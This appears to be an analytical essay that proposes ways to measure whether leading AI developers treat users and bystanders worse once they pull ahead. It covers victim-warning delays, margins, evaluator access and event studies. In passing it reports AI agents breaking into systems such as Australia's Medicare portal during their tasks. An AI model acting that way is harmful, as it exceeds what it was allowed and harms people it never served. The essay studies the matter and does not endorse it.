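| Selection | The leader treats powerless people as it always did, but differently from the companies it beat | A new leader brings its own habits | Winners and losers treated powerless people alike before anyone led |
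| Security | Conduct improves once the developer has nobody left to fear | Conduct worsens as the fear returns | A developer with nothing to fear stays harsh even where kindness is cheap |

The competition and security explanations both imply that a developer will behave better once its lead is secure, but they differ on when the improvement should begin. Suppose rivals can't catch a developer but Congress could still break it up. If competition was the only cause of its worse conduct, the improvement should already be visible. If fear was the cause, the improvement shouldn't be expected while Congress remains a threat.

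Anthropic has publicly made a version of the competition prediction by saying it would consider pausing if it were well ahead. To test this, someone has to define "well ahead" before the results come in. In Anthropic Files Its S-1, thezvi reads the company's share filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, but a company could still claim that with a year's lead.

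A decisive lead could be defined as one of at least 7 points on Epoch AI's index that lasts a year. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 7 points is about six months of progress. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, far short of a year. Researchers would also need to record how much leverage affected people have over the developer, since a capability lead doesn't remove it.

### How much should one broken pledge count?

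Suppose someone thinks competition and dependence are equally likely, and considers no other explanation. The probabilities below are invented.

In a close race, a developer drops a pledge with probability 0.6 if competition drives its conduct and 0.5 if dependence does. A dropped pledge is therefore very weak evidence for the competition account, raising its probability from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

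Once the lead is secure, the probability of dropping the pledge is only 0.1 under the competition explanation, because the competitive pressure has gone. Under the dependence explanation it remains 0.5, if the public was no more able to enforce the pledge before the lead was secure. In this case, a dropped pledge raises the probability of the dependence explanation from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. A kept pledge would lower it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

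Many broken pledges in a close race are weak evidence too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their internal red lines for halting development, according to Seoul Shinmun. Four independent cases would raise the probability of the competition account to 67%. But the institute warned that each retreat pressures other companies to follow, so the four cases may provide little more evidence than one.

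The 83% depends heavily on the 0.1. If new laws or a change of strategy often led secure leaders to drop pledges, the 0.1 might instead be 0.3, and the same broken pledge would raise the probability of dependence only to 63%.

### What to measure

The delay in warning people is the number of days between a developer discovering that it has harmed someone and telling them. It was at least 29 days when OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI warned its own customers much sooner when an attacker stole data about them in November 2025 from Mixpanel, a company that analysed website traffic for OpenAI. *'Transparency Is Important To Us'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November and that OpenAI had emailed customers by the 27th.

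Companies without a leading AI model can provide a baseline. The note-taking software company Notion heard on 2 November 2026 about a break-in at its supplier Fireworks AI, which at first thought the attackers had reached only test data. Notion got a confirmed list of the stolen data on 8 November and began warning customers the next day, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Both companies knew whom to email, whereas OpenAI first had to find the Australian incident in its own records. A fair study would therefore compare break-ins by AI agents only with one another.

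California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, but the report goes to a state emergency office and the victim may never see it. A law could instead require developers to record when they found each incident and when they told the victim, and to let auditors check the dates.

Comparing prices with costs requires figures that private companies rarely publish, but Anthropic had to publish some of them to sell shares. After paying to serve its customers, it kept 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For 2024 the figure was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Under Lerner's pricing formula, a firm with a 12% margin would lose about 8% of its sales if it raised prices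 by 1%, while a firm with an 85% margin would lose only about 1.2%. If these margins are taken at face value, Anthropic's customers had become much less able to leave.

That reading is probably wrong or too simple, because Anthropic said demand exceeded its computing capacity, and a firm with more orders than it can fill can charge more even if customers could easily leave. Anthropic also said its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Expensive short-term computing lowered the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing bill from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

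The 85% figure also excludes the cost of developing models. Models released since April brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep developing new ones. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* counts half of research spending as a cost of sales, which lowers the margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%. A better test would compare margins on customers who can easily switch with margins on those who can't, once computing power is plentiful. Anthropic doesn't publish that comparison, and OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

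The gap between a developer's internal and public models shows how much capability it keeps for itself. Researchers could count the days between a model's first internal use and its public release, or give the best internal and public models the same test on the same day. Outsiders can get the necessary access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

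Anthropic's accounts offer a rough substitute. The company spent at most 44% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. However, much of the rest went into training models that it would later release to the public, and it doesn't publish how much. An auditor could report the length of the gap in days without revealing how a model works.

Researchers could record how many days of notice a developer gives users before cutting them off, whether it gives a reason, and how it handles appeals. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and appeals. If few appeals succeed, the bans may have been correct, or nobody may have read the appeals properly. An outside reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample to find out. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons for bans and accept complaints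 for at least six months afterward, though it is less clear which chatbots it covers.

Developers may also enforce their terms selectively. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include rival developers that trained models on Claude's answers. Researchers could check whether Anthropic cuts off rivals sooner than it cuts off other offenders who pay it as much.

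Promised money should count as paid only when it reaches someone the company doesn't control. Anthropic has issued 846,840,960 shares to its own public benefit subsidiary, and by this standard it has paid out none of them yet. Counting shares instead of dollars keeps a rising share price from looking like generosity. The pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares aren't binding, as Mint notes. Anthropic's promise to match donations has begun to cost it money, with about $2 billion in charges recorded in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. The OpenAI Foundation has to report its grants in its tax return, and Anthropic's fund could publish a similar list.

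### Counting audits is not enough

METR's list of its work from January to early November 2026 includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. The companies decided whether to take part, and some reviews went much deeper than others, so these counts don't show that Anthropic is three times as open.

Any of the four developers in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back when they wanted to remove information. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were hard to defend and not very relevant. By Emerson's account of power, the companies had the advantage because METR needed access more than they needed its report.

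Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to its own risk staff's. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly challenge what it removes, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks for Anthropic, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

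Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already ran a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business.

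A useful measure would record what the evaluators could see, how long they had, who paid them and who could stop them from publishing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to classify evaluators' access, partly because the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. If evaluators used this classification every year, it would be easy to spot a developer that gave them less access as its lead grew.

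### Before and after a jump in capability

An event study would compare conduct before and after a jump in capability that put one developer clearly ahead. Researchers should date the jump from the day staff started using the new model, since managers know about a lead before the public does. They would record each measure for six months before and after that day, for both the leader and its rivals.

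Suppose the leader's median delay in warning victims rises from 10 days to 25, while its rivals' rises from 12 to 17. The leader's delay grew by 15 days and the rivals' by 5, so the estimated effect of the lead is 10 days. This assumes that without the lead, both delays would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the delays moved together before the leader pulled ahead. If the rivals slowed only because they copied the leader, the true effect would be 15 days.

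One such event would prove little, because with five developers the leader would show the largest decline by chance one time in five. The probability that two separate leaders would each show the largest decline by chance after their own jumps in capability is one in 25, so researchers would need to observe several clear leads.

Even a large change in conduct is hard to interpret, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs, a much smaller developer, rose from second-to-last to first, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. OpenAI's fall fits the dependence effect, but Meta fell further without having the most capable models.

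Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports scores ranging from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Competition alone doesn't easily explain this range, although IBM isn't trying to build the most capable models. The index's new criteria may also have affected some companies more than others.

### People who lost leverage and people who kept it

Comparing groups of one developer's users avoids many of the differences between companies, just as comparing nurses with cleaners did for merged hospitals. Suppose a developer gets so far ahead in coding that programmers have no good alternative to its models, while translators still have several. Before it pulled ahead, it gave both groups 30 days' notice of changes to its terms. Afterwards it gives programmers 10 days and translators 25.

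Notice fell by 20 days for programmers and by 5 for translators. The 15-day difference is the estimated effect of losing alternatives, which supports the dependence effect. If corruption were the whole explanation, both groups should have lost about the same amount. The 5 days that both groups lost might come from managers caring less about everyone, or from an overworked legal department.

The company's conduct after its lead closes provides another check. If a rival releases an equally good coding model and programmers get 25 days' notice again within a few months, dependence becomes a more likely explanation. If they still get only 10 days a year later, corruption becomes more plausible, though the company may have kept the new terms out of habit.

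Testing the revelation effect requires comparing companies. Researchers could rank developers now by how quickly they warn obscure bystanders with almost no leverage, then keep the ranking until some of those developers gain a lead. If the slowest to warn also treat their customers worst once those customers can't leave, the lead will have revealed a difference that already existed.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

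If danger is the real reason a developer restricts a model, the developer should lift the restriction once open-weight models can do the same things, since it would no longer protect anyone. The developer should also refuse business partners whose security is no better than that of the applicants it rejects. Researchers would have to exclude restrictions that a government ordered, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

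New laws can hide the effect of a lead. If a developer gains its lead in the same month that a reporting deadline takes effect, it may warn victims faster even though its concern for them has fallen. Comparing places with and without the law would help separate the law's effect from the lead's. A clear improvement only where the law applied would also support the dependence effect, because the law gives people leverage.

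Publicity changes how many incidents become known. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins from months earlier. A study that dated incidents by their disclosure would show conduct suddenly getting worse when it had not. Researchers should date incidents by when the agent acted, and include those found in company records as well as those in the news.

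The effects of growth could also be mistaken for the effects of taking the lead. Anthropic had a few hundred employees in 2023 and about 5,300 by September 2026, as thezvi notes. A larger company runs more agents and causes more incidents, and more people may have to approve each warning. Incidents per million agent runs are therefore a fairer measure than total incidents, and the best comparison is with companies that grew quickly without taking the lead.

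The hardest problem is that a developer may stage good conduct while people are watching. A developer that expects to dominate has a strong incentive to behave well until it does. If a caring company would treat people well before it dominates with probability 0.95, and an uncaring but patient one with probability 0.9, good conduct would raise the chance that the company cares from 50% to only 51%. Auditors can make staging harder by examining old records chosen at random, without telling the company in advance which ones.

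Companies can also stay out of a comparison. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 ratings, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. If the worst-behaved companies refuse to take part, or quietly leave halfway through, the results will make the industry look better than it is. Evaluators could prevent quiet withdrawals by announcing the participants before they start.

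### Waiting for full dominance

The clearest test would be to observe a developer that nobody could restrain any longer, but by then nobody could act on the result. Smaller leads can also end before anyone knows what the leader did with them. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, a delay longer than the median lead. An event study would need at least six months of data after a jump. If the leading developer automated its research during that time, it might be impossible to restrain by the time the study was finished.

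Researchers could start by observing how developers treat people over whom they already have great power, such as bystanders who don't know that an AI agent has harmed them, or small customers who can't afford to switch. Bad conduct towards these people would be a useful warning, but good conduct would be less informative because developers still have to worry that the press or a court will find out.

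A safeguard that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100 is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 5%, so governments don't need to be 83% sure before they act. They could decide now which results would trigger which safeguards. For example, they could give auditors legal powers to inspect any developer whose median delay in warning victims doubles within a year. Agreeing on such a rule would be much harder after one developer had pulled far ahead, because that developer would know the rule was aimed at it.
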